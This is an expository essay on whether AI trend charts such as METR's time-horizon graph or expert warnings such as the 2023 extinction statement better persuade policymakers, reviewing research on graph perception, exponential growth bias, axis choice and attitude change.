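# Trend Charts and Expert Warnings in Persuading Policymakers

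## What is being compared, and what counts as persuading an official

Governments deciding whether to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face dangers that lie mostly in the future. People who want them to act offer two main kinds of evidence. A trend chart is a graph of a measured quantity over time, presented as evidence of where things are heading. An expert warning is a statement in words, by people with recognised expertise, that something is dangerous and needs action. Both are older than the debate about AI. Scientists used them for the ozone layer, the climate and COVID-19, and some of the evidence on how they affect officials (elected politicians, ministers, negotiators and civil servants) comes from those cases.

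The need for such evidence comes from what *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Charts and warnings are both ways of asking officials to act before conclusive data arrive.

The best-known trend chart in this debate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Over six years, time horizons had doubled about every seven months.

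The best-known expert warning is a single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It states, without a figure or an argument, that reducing the danger of AI causing human extinction should be "a global priority", and it puts that danger beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

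METR's researchers wanted a better way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. The organisers of the 2023 statement wrote in a preamble that they hoped to "open up discussion", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Neither the chart nor the statement began as a pitch for a particular law, but others then took both to officials. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox writes that an official with time to track only one indicator should arguably track METR's chart. The British campaign group ControlAI uses expert warnings instead. It asks parliamentarians to endorse a text whose opening line cites the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who have called extinction risk a priority.

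### Where the two run together

Many messages have features of both, such as a warning that contains a number. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who wrote short passages in which experts predict that AI could replace workers in a wide range of professions, and varied the year (2026, 2030 or 2060). Readers of those passages have no measurement to inspect and can only decide whether to trust the forecasters. The probabilities that AI researchers give in surveys are also warnings, because they measure expert opinion. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a large survey in which researchers assigned "non-negligible" probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

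A chart can encode judgement. METR acknowledges that its estimates depend on which tasks its staff chose and which people they timed. Someone also had to choose the 50% success rate and the years to include. A line through the 2024 and 2025 models alone puts month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier than the line through all six years.

One way to classify a message that mixes data with expert opinion is to ask what evidence would remain without the names. The extinction statement would be a sentence anybody could have written. METR's chart would still show results that another group could try to reproduce, because METR released its data and code. A minister cannot rerun the tests and so still has to trust that METR ran them properly, but that is trust in measurement, whereas accepting the statement requires trust in the signatories' judgement of danger. The chart does not measure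 harm, so an official who sees the line climb needs some other reason to conclude that more capable systems are dangerous.

### Belief, attention and decision

"Persuading an official" can mean changing what the official thinks is true (belief), getting the official to take up the issue (attention), or changing what the official does (decision). Researchers have measured all three, usually in separate studies.

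In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave Brazilian mayors the results of evaluation studies, and the mayors revised their beliefs accordingly.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and measured attention by counting clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with an email that only described the sender.

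A second experiment in Brazil by Hjort and colleagues is a clear example of research changing officials' decisions. They told mayors about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

The evidence suggests that a message can change one of these outcomes without changing the others, so a click does not mean that a law will follow. Menon and Zhang's passages, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment among 2,440 US adults, but according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they did not change policy preferences. In climate research, *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports a test of three messages about what other people do or think. None raised belief in climate change. One raised support for climate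 policy, two made people more willing to share climate information online, and one of those two reduced the number of trees that participants planted in a task with real consequences.

Groups can also differ on one outcome but not on another, so measuring only belief can lead to wrong predictions about action. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, studied 51,224 people in 60 countries. Liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many trees the two groups planted.

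All of those participants were members of the public, but there is at least a hint of the same pattern among officials. Stories drew state legislators' attention in the Schiffs' experiment, whereas Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The findings do not contradict each other, because the subjects differ (AI and childcare), but they do mean that a campaigner who counts clicks may not be measuring persuasion.

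A chart or warning can have one of these effects on an official without the others, because each depends on different things. Attention depends on how full the official's day is. Belief depends on what the official already knows and whom the official trusts. A decision needs legal power, money, allies and a specific thing to do. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that a British parliamentarian told García Martínez, a ControlAI campaigner, halfway through a briefing, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A Brazilian mayor can have reminder letters sent out more or less at will, so the 10-point effect is a poor guide to AI regulation, where a single legislator controls very little. A decision also doesn't require belief, since legislators sometimes vote for a bill because their party tells them to.

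### What kinds of evidence exist

Most experiments on charts and warnings use members of the public. Researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and then question them, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the message. Samples can run to thousands, but the results may not apply to officials. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked US officials and the public the same factual questions, and the officials were consistently better informed but just as divided by party. A chart that teaches an ordinary reader something may therefore tell an official nothing new, and there is little reason to expect less partisan resistance from officials. Most of these experiments also record answers only minutes after a single exposure, so they don't show whether an effect would last through a legislative session.

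Opinion polls resemble these experiments but cannot show what changed people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that pollsters put the exact wording of the extinction statement to 1,001 US voters in July 2023, and 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. Polls of this design measure how many people agree with the statement, but not how many changed their minds because Hinton and Bengio had signed it.

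Experiments on officials themselves remove the problem of audience, but they are rare, partly because there are often too few officials to study. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that they chose state legislators partly because there are enough of them to analyse. In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg compared politicians' interest in statistics with their interest in other kinds of information by emailing some 6,000 candidates in Danish local elections, about 1,500 for each type of message. Groups of that size let them measure a difference in click rates to within about three percentage points. If the 650 members of the British House of Commons were split into two equal groups and clicked at a similar rate, the margin of error would be nearly seven points, while the largest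 difference in the Danish study was 3.7. Experiments are therefore hardest to run on the officials with the most power over AI, and results come mainly from local and state politics.

These experiments also tend to measure what is easy to count, usually clicks, though some go further. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, measured legislators' public support for actual bills. In one legislature, the same policy briefing won support when a legislative staffer gave it but not when an outside advocate did. This makes it hard to credit an effect to the chart or the warning alone, since somebody always delivers it.

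Interviews can reveal steps that a click rate doesn't show. They matter most for legislative staff, who gather and summarise information before a member sees it. Politicians can also describe how they filter information themselves. Those who talked to Senninger and Seeberg said that they often hear of a problem from citizens first and then check statistics to see whether it is real. But people are not always good judges of what persuaded them, and politicians may tell a researcher that they follow the numbers because it is flattering. Those who agree to talk may also be unusual. Eighteen of the ninety candidates whom the Danish researchers approached agreed.

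Campaigners' own accounts have a further weakness, which is the lack of a comparison group. García Martínez reports that more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's statement by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings. That is a substantial number for a statement that mentions extinction. But she also names other causes from the same months, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Nobody briefed a similar group of parliamentarians with a chart for comparison.

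Unlike the experiments, historical cases involve ministers and negotiators making expensive decisions over several years, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of a picture. If scientists publish a striking graph and governments sign a treaty two years later, the graph arrived together with the discovery it depicts, which would have been news even as a table of figures. Newspapers covered it, scientists testified, and companies may have changed their position for other reasons. There is no comparison group of governments that received the same discovery without the graph. Officials also do not come across information at random, a problem that Senninger and Seeberg raise about earlier research on politicians generally. A minister who already means to act may look for a graph to justify it. People also remember the graphs that came before famous decisions, and histories mostly omit the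 ones that officials ignored.

A historical case can still settle some questions, and dates are the most useful evidence. If negotiators had agreed on the main terms before they saw the picture, the picture did not produce those terms, no matter how often people later said it did.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared a group of officials shown an AI trend chart with a group shown an expert warning. Any answer about which persuades officials more is therefore limited, because it has to be inferred from studies of something else.

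The Schiffs' study comes closest, since it concerned AI and reached legislators. But its "expert information" was neutral, factual material with fact sheets, which is neither a trend chart nor a warning, and the emails went out in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. In the Danish experiment, 26.9% of candidates clicked when the email offered statistics, against 23.2% when it offered an account of media coverage. They clicked before seeing any figures, so the result reflects their interest in numbers, not the effect of a graph. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that did randomise warnings about AI. Each participant read either a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. But the participants were AI experts, and none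 of the passages was a chart.

Confident claims on the subject therefore rest on impressions. For example, the essay *Measuring is not enough anymore* suggests that governments "do seem to be effectively informed" by evidence like the time-horizon graph. That may well be right, but the essay supports it with an advocacy group's article citing the graph, which is evidence about advocates rather than governments.

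A proper test would need at least four groups of officials: one that sees the chart, one that reads the warning, one that gets both and one that gets neither, all from the same sender. It would have to record beliefs and clicks, then wait months to see who sponsored or voted for anything. The group that gets both is important because officials usually see the two kinds of evidence together. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, combines measurements of AI capability with the judgement of over 100 experts, and a minister who acted after reading it could not easily say which had been persuasive.

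## How a reader gets a trend out of a graph

People read a trend chart in a fairly regular order. They first notice the shape, such as whether a line rises steeply or gently. Then they read the title, labels and axis numbers, which takes more effort but can correct their first impression. Finally, they extend the line in their heads to predict what comes next. A hurried reader may never get past the shape, and first impressions of a graph are hard to change later.

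### Shape and slope

Much of what researchers know about how people read a graph at first glance goes back to two experiments at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported in *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984). Participants judged by eye what percentage one charted value was of a larger one, and each experiment produced usable answers from 51 people. They could compare bars on the same baseline by the positions of their tops. For segments higher up in a stacked bar, they had to compare lengths, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. Errors with pie charts, where people compare angles, were about twice as large as with bar charts of the same numbers.

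The results fitted a ranking that Cleveland and McGill had drawn up beforehand, mostly from earlier research on perception. It runs from the features people judge most accurately to those they judge least accurately:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along separate scales that do not line up
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

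Readers of a trend chart find the value of a point from its position, which people judge well. They see the trend from direction, the slope of the real or imagined line from one point to the next. Cleveland and McGill illustrated this by redrawing a curved scatter of points as pairs of bars. Readers could still find every value, but the curve had practically vanished. In their follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, people judged slopes less accurately than positions or lengths, though more accurately than areas. So a reader can easily see that a line is rising but judge poorly how fast. The same data also look steeper in a tall, narrow chart than in a wide, flat one.

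The ranking has held up well as an average. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated the work online with 50 people judging each chart, who again judged position more accurately than length. Angle did no worse than length, although theory had suggested it would. The ranking is a weaker guide to any one reader. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues collected 130,800 judgements from 109 people and estimated that fewer than 40% share the standard order of bar charts first and pie charts second. Differences between people were larger than differences between pie, bubble and stacked-bar charts.

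The features that catch the eye are also not always the ones people read accurately. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 105 people on single marks with no axes around them. Area was among the worst features for estimating a value but the best for spotting an odd one out in a tenth of a second, although the design of the images may explain part of that. A large shaded region in a chart could therefore draw attention at a glance without helping the reader estimate values accurately.

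None of these people were officials, but that matters less here than in studies of opinion, because officials probably see graphs much as other people do. Cleveland and McGill's subjects included technically trained staff and people with no technical background, mostly housewives, and the two groups were equally accurate.

### Lines, bars and labels

Whether a graph uses a line or bars changes what people think it is about. In *Bars and Lines*, Zacks and Tversky gave 69 Stanford students a graph of two unlabelled points, drawn either as two bars or as one line, and asked them to describe it in one sentence. Every student who saw the line described a trend ("as X increases, Y decreases"), while all but five of those who saw bars compared two separate things, even though the two kinds of description logically carry the same information.

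Zacks and Tversky explain this partly by how the shapes look. A bar encloses one value and separates it from its neighbours, while a line connects values and shows the slope directly. The students were probably not applying a rule from a statistics course, because few had taken one. The association also held when students drew graphs from written descriptions. In another experiment with 99 students, those who read that height "increases" from one group to another tended to draw a line, and those who read that it was "greater" tended to draw bars.

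Labels affect whether readers see a trend in a graph, but in an experiment by Zacks and Tversky, the choice between a line and bars had about twice as strong an effect. They showed 106 students graphs with height on the vertical axis and two points labelled either as 10- and 12-year-olds or as female and male. Students described trends more often for age, as they should, but three of the 25 who saw a line joining the sexes also described one. One of them wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is."

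AI models are separate products, so a chart of AI progress could give each one its own bar, and readers would tend to ask which is best. With a line fitted through the same results, they are more likely to see one thing that is growing and to ask where it will be next year.

A careful reader can check that impression against the axes, which show whether the vertical scale starts at zero, which years the chart covers and how much each step up represents. A rise from 50 to 55 fills the full height of the chart if the vertical axis runs from 50 to 55, but is barely visible if it runs from 0 to 100.

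### Guessing what comes next

People extend straight lines quite well but do much worse with exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate this growth, usually by assuming that the quantity increases by a similar amount each period.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured how much people underestimate exponential growth, and Timmers and Wagenaar restate the result in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. People saw the start of a series that grew as *e^(bx)*, where *x* is time and *b* sets the rate of growth, and continued it by intuition. The true series multiplies by *e^b* at each step, but people answered as if it multiplied by *αe^(βb)*, where *α* is usually close to 1 and *β* is the share of the exponent that they take into account. For most people,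 *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph.

Those values imply enormous errors. Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Five years later it should reach 22,026. With *α* at 1, a person with a *β* of 0.20 would expect about 400, and one with a *β* of 0.04 about 180. The graph was therefore worse than a plain list of numbers at conveying where compounding leads, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a graph alone to convey it.

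More data points do not correct people's underestimates of exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers attribute the error to the growth factor people infer from the series, which is too small but applied consistently. Inverting the series did help, for example by reporting how much petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol. When students saw falling numbers, about a quarter extrapolated correctly.

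In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether correcting the bias also changes what people want done. They ran three studies with Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of US COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%, because their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

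In another study, a random half of the participants read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace. Their guesses curved upwards more, and they supported social distancing more than the other half did (p = 0.019). In the remaining study, everybody learned the current case count and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days ahead. Some first wrote guesses at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made only the final guess, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis linked the change in support to the higher estimates.

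The effect on policy views may be narrower than that suggests. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the forecasting study with German political science students, 124 of whom gave usable answers. Students who had help with the doubling gave estimates 142% higher and approved more of limits on social contact, but their approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-remote schooling did not rise significantly. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10–15% of the original study's American participants answered carelessly or at random, which would have pushed its estimates upwards.

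Correcting the bias helps people work out what a constant doubling time implies, but it doesn't help them predict whether the doubling time will stay constant. The German students started from 50,000 US cases on 25 March, and five doublings give 1.6 million by 9 April. The real count that day was under half a million because growth had slowed.

Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people underestimated the growth less when they were given the doubling time. This favours giving the doubling time in captions rather than a percentage.

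### The same growth on two kinds of axis

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so evenly spaced marks might be labeled 0, 20, 40 and 60. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the labels might be 1, 10 and 100. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals appears as an ever-steeper curve on a linear axis and as a straight line on a logarithmic one.

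Suppose two quantities start at 1. One doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizons did over six years, and the other doubles every four months. In two years, the faster one doubles six times and so grows 64-fold (2⁶). The slower one doubles about 3.4 times and grows about 11-fold.

| Months from start | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
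| 12 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 22.6 | 5.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 10.8 |

On a linear axis that runs up to 64, the faster curve stays in the bottom eighth of the frame for the first year and makes half of its rise in the last four months. A hurried reader sees a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump, and may well conclude that something changed recently, although the doubling time was the same throughout. The slower curve ends only about a sixth of the way up and looks like a gentle climb. On its own chart, with an axis that stops at 11, it fills the frame and looks alarming.

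On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100, both trends are straight lines. The faster one ends nine-tenths of the way up and the slower one just over halfway. The hurried reader now correctly sees that neither doubling time has changed, but is likely to come away thinking that progress is steady and manageable. The gap is also easy to underestimate, because the faster line ends less than twice as high as the slower one, while the quantity it represents is six times as large.

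Experiments have produced mixed results on which axis people read better. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw 20 days of a simulated epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their underestimates were largest on a linear axis, especially when its range allowed for a much larger outbreak, which flattened the early curve. Their estimates were far closer on a logarithmic axis. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as real data usually are. A logarithmic axis reduced the error.

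Romano and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2020, in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. Americans who saw COVID-19 deaths on a logarithmic axis understood the course of the epidemic less well and made worse predictions than those who saw the same deaths on a linear axis. The two groups also had different policy preferences. In a Canadian experiment that year, Sevi and colleagues found that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement.

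Differences in the data probably explain much of the conflict over predictions. The simulated epidemics kept growing almost exponentially, which a logarithmic axis shows as a nearly straight line, whereas real deaths in 2020 did not keep doubling at regular intervals. Questions about size are also harder on a logarithmic axis, because the reader has to convert distances back into amounts. A sensible rule would be to use a logarithmic axis to show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, and a linear one to show how much has been added. With either axis, an official who has half a minute for a chart may need a sentence that gives the answer.

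### Uncertainty bands

Forecasters often shade a band around a line to show the range in which they expect the true value to fall. Readers can misread the band. On hurricane maps, for example, a widening cone shows where the centre of the storm might go, but many people think its width shows the size of the storm.

Even a reader who knows what the band means may misjudge its width. Cleveland and McGill noticed that people comparing two curves look at the shortest distance between them instead of the vertical distance, so the gap seems to shrink where the curves are steep. They thought the effect was so obvious that they did not run an experiment on it. The edges of an uncertainty band are two such curves, so the band should look narrower than it is around a forecast that bends sharply upwards, which is where the forecast is least certain.

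The choice of axis also affects how uncertainty looks. If a forecast of 64 could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true value could be anywhere from 32 to 128. On a logarithmic axis this band extends equally far above and below the line, but on a linear axis it extends twice as far above, which draws attention to the most extreme outcome. Compounding also widens the band quickly. If analysts do not know whether a quantity doubles every four months or every seven, their band runs from about 11 to 64 times the starting value after two years, and from about 116 to 4,096 times after four. An official who sees such a wide band may decide that nobody knows what will happen, and overlook that even its lower edge is a more than hundredfold increase.

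## Whether graphs change minds more than text does

An official can read a trend correctly and not believe it, or believe it and still see no reason to act. Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023), in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, distinguish beliefs about particular facts from attitudes, which are overall judgements for or against something, such as vaccination. Attitudes, including support for a law, depend on beliefs but also on identity, emotion and values, so a person can accept a new fact without changing their attitude.

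The experimental evidence that graphs change minds more than text does is fairly good for beliefs about a measured quantity and much weaker for attitudes. The popular claim does not distinguish between the two, as in the title of the World Economic Forum's *Charts change hearts and minds better than words do* (2018).

### Three experiments on unwelcome facts

The most direct evidence comes from Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*. To study why so many Americans hold misperceptions, meaning factual beliefs that contradict the available evidence, they ran three experiments on facts that some participants would rather not accept. In each, a random group saw a line graph. Another random half did a self-affirmation exercise, writing about a time when a value they cared about had made them feel good about themselves. Nyhan and Reifler expected people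 who felt secure to find unwelcome facts easier to admit. Unless noted, the results below are for people who did not do the exercise.

The Iraq experiment was part of a national online survey of 1,000 people in October 2008. Everybody read that the United States had sent 30,000 extra troops to Iraq in 2007, and some also saw a graph of weekly insurgent attacks, which had since fallen sharply. The fall was unwelcome news for people who wanted to withdraw. Among them, 56% of those who didn't see the graph thought attacks had increased or stayed the same, compared with 33% of those who did.

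In February 2011, Nyhan and Reifler recruited 472 people online and showed some of them a graph of US employment under President Obama. Jobs had risen from 129.3 million to 130.3 million in a year, an increase of less than 1% that would hardly show on an axis starting at zero. The graph made answers more accurate both among people who approved of Obama's handling of the economy and among those who disapproved. The most resistant were disapprovers who considered the economy the country's most important issue. Without the graph or the exercise, 93% of them were wrong about the direction of the change in jobs. The exercise alone cut that to 69%, and the graph alone cut it by roughly three times as much.

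The first two experiments compared a graph with no information, so a plain sentence might have worked as well. Only the third experiment, on global temperature, compared a graph with text. In July and August 2011, about 356 Republicans saw a graph of temperatures since 1940, read a paragraph about the same records, or got neither. They then said whether temperatures had gone up, stayed about the same or gone down over the last thirty years. The graph reduced the share who denied any warming from 35% to 12% among strong Republicans and from 49% to 10% among other Republicans.

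The paragraph had no significant effect on either group, and the graph did significantly better than the paragraph in both. On the full five-point scale, where 1 means temperatures have gone up a lot, the average answer was 2.38 with no information, 2.27 after the paragraph and 1.71 after the graph. The percentages are rough because they are estimates from a statistical model, and because dividing 356 people by treatment and by strength of party loyalty leaves only about 30 in each subgroup.

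The graph's advantage over text also disappeared on a broader question, which asked whether global warming was a proven fact or "a theory that has not yet been proven". The graph reduced the share of less committed Republicans who chose "theory" from 65% to 41%, but the share among strong Republicans barely changed, from 50% to 48%. The graph and the paragraph did not differ measurably in either group. Groups this small could hide a modest difference, but there was no gap as large as the one on the temperature question.

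Strong Republicans who did the self-affirmation exercise and then saw the graph were less likely to call global warming a theory (33% did). That would fit the idea that they had found the conclusion threatening. But the exercise did not make people more receptive to the graphs about Iraq or jobs, so this is weak evidence.

### Whether the paragraph had the same information

Nyhan and Reifler describe the paragraph as equivalent to the graph, and for the temperature question it nearly was. Its third sentence reports a rise of about 0.5°C over the last three decades, which answers the question directly. The graph also showed what had happened in each decade, using four sets of records from 1940 to 2010, but nobody needed that extra data to answer correctly.

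The answer was much easier to find on the graph, where the lines visibly rise, than in the paragraph of text. The paragraph is about 100 words long and opens with a 48-word sentence that lists four scientific institutions. The next sentence mentions "peaks and valleys", which could even suggest that temperatures go up and down without a trend. The paragraph doesn't mention the rise until more than 60 words in. A single sentence saying that the world had warmed by half a degree in thirty years would have been a tougher comparison for the graph, but Nyhan and Reifler did not test one.

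Skimming is probably not the whole explanation. Nyhan and Reifler had excluded people who failed a check on whether they read instructions. They also found no difference in reading time between the graph and the paragraph, and few differences in what people recalled afterwards. Some participants may have read the paragraph, remembered it and not believed it. Graphs are plausibly harder to argue with than written claims because people work out the conclusion for themselves, but the experiments were not designed to show why graphs work or whether the corrections last.

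Someone preparing a briefing can safely conclude that a clear graph conveys the direction of a trend better than a dense paragraph does. It is still unclear whether it also does so better than a good headline.

### Charts against tables, and charts as decoration

Anshul Pandey and colleagues tested attitudes more directly in 2014. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (Fratamico, 2014) summarises their main experiment, in which 720 American participants rated their agreement with a claim, read evidence for it with figures in either charts or tables, and then rated their agreement again. The claims were that violent video games do not contribute to youth violence, that cutting corporate income tax creates jobs, and that imprisonment does not reduce crime.

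Among people without a strong view, charts were about 8% more persuasive than tables. The advantage was small, but it concerned claims that the data could not settle. One set of figures, for example, showed video game sales quadrupling between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. Both trends could occur if games were harmless, or if games caused some violence while other factors reduced it. Participants who did not change their minds gave reasons such as scepticism about the data and attachment to core beliefs.

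Charts are not always the better format, even for conveying facts. Xiong et al. (2022) found that people were more likely to compare ratios when they saw data in a table, and that those who compared ratios were more likely to answer correctly.

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink claimed in 2014 that even a trivial chart persuades because people associate charts with science. As The Journalist's Resource describes, they gave 61 people information about a drug that supposedly prevented colds, and half also saw a bar graph. According to Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, 97% of those who saw the graph believed in the drug, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. Each group had about 30 people, so the difference was around nine people. They ran another experiment with 56 people to test whether the graph worked simply by repeating the information, and one with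 57 people that used a chemical formula instead. They concluded that the scientific look was responsible, partly because the effect was larger among people who believed more in science.

In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) suspected a simpler explanation, that the graph had helped people judge how well the drug worked. They repeated the study four times, with 623 people in total. The graph seemed to improve understanding very slightly, but text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less.

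Journals have since retracted several of Wansink's other papers, though Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018) reports that they had not retracted this one. Tal said that he had designed and run the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of its datasets and got the same result. Even a correct analysis of a small sample can mislead, however. The replications are better evidence because they had more than five times as many participants as the two original graph experiments. There is little reason, then, to expect officials to believe a message about AI just because it comes with a chart.

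### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

Markant and colleagues measured both beliefs and attitudes in the same 331 people, which most earlier studies had not done. Participants first rated their support for policies to increase COVID-19 vaccination or labour union membership. For each topic, they then looked at six scatterplots of real data from US states, such as vaccination rates against death rates. Before and after seeing each scatterplot, they tilted a line on the screen to show how strongly they thought the two variables were related.

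Participants' beliefs moved clearly towards the data. People with neutral attitudes moved about as far as the data warranted, while people with strong attitudes moved less. The shortfall was clearest among opponents of vaccination who saw data in its favour.

Attitudes barely changed on average. On a scale from −4 to 4, the mean change was 0.002 points for vaccination and 0.03 for unions. In the statistical analysis, these results were at least 40 times more likely if attitudes had stayed the same than if they had changed.

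However, the experiment was not a strong attempt at persuasion. Many participants already strongly favoured vaccination, so their support could not rise much. The union data pointed in different directions, which gave no reason to expect average support to rise or fall. The scatterplots also came without any argument. In the companion paper *Can Data Visualizations Change Minds?*, Markant, Rogha and colleagues suggest that lasting attitude change requires people to think through what the data imply and connect this to what they already know.

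An earlier experiment that did include an argument found that charts can shift attitudes more than text. In *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda showed 160 Americans slides arguing that opioid addiction is a medical condition and that needle exchanges do not encourage drug use. Everyone read the same arguments, but the supporting numbers appeared either in bar charts or in sentences. Participants also had to write down what they thought the data showed. Before and after the slides, they answered 16 questions, some about whether they supported new laws and public funding for treatment.

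Total scores moved towards the argument by 6.1 points with charts and about 4.3 points with text. This is the best evidence that charts do more than correct facts, but the estimated effect of 0.31 standard deviations is not very precise, with a margin of error from zero to 0.63. The text version produced about 70% as much change as the charts, so most of the movement seems to have come from the content the two versions shared.

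Correcting a fact can also change an attitude that depends on it. Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, asked 483 Democrats and Republicans how much the other party's supporters favoured political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, their guesses were far too high. Some then saw charts of the real answers. Those shown the average alone, or the average with every individual response, reported less support for such actions themselves than people shown no data. A chart that summarised the range of responses as an interval was less effective.

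This probably worked because some people tolerate extreme tactics on their own side when they believe the other side is already prepared to use them. Learning that the other side is milder removes that justification. The experiment had no group that received the same correction in words, so it cannot show that the charts were necessary. The effect may also be fragile. Markant, Sah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar correction stopped working once participants read a caveat about the uncertainty of polls.

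Strong feelings do not guarantee a change in policy views either. Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026), in *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text*, showed 800 people identical bar charts of US mass shootings, with a title about either the total number of deaths since 2001 or the 19 children killed at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On a nine-point scale, mood fell by 1.8 points with the Uvalde title and by about 1.3 with the general one. But support for stricter gun laws afterwards was 4.11 out of 5 with the Uvalde title and 4.06 with the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. People whose mood fell further were slightly more supportive afterwards, but the title's indirect effect through mood was only about a hundredth of a point. Support was also high to begin with, which left little room for an increase.

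### Why a fact is easier to move

A trend graph shows readers whether attacks fell or temperatures rose. Whether they think the government should respond also depends on the cause, the cost of acting, who would pay, and whether they trust the government to act well. The graph usually contains none of this information, so readers rely on what they already think.

People with firm views are also good at finding reasons to discount a graph. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people online and 10 in person to interpret deliberately ambiguous scatterplots. Participants accepted patterns that fitted their beliefs about cause and effect and added supporting detail, but when a pattern did not fit, they tended to suggest hidden factors or problems with how the data had been selected. Because such objections are sometimes correct, the habit is hard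 to notice in oneself.

Other readers suspect whoever made the chart. Georgia Tech reports on an experiment by Stokes and Xiong in which participants consistently judged charts that supported one of two parties to be biased, even more so when they disagreed with the accompanying text. An official who thinks campaigners made a chart might therefore dismiss it before considering the data.

### What this predicts for a chart of AI progress

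These results come mostly from studies of the public, though one experiment on graphs involved climate negotiators, so applying them to an official looking at METR's time-horizon chart is an extrapolation. The predicted effect depends mostly on how firm the official's views already are.

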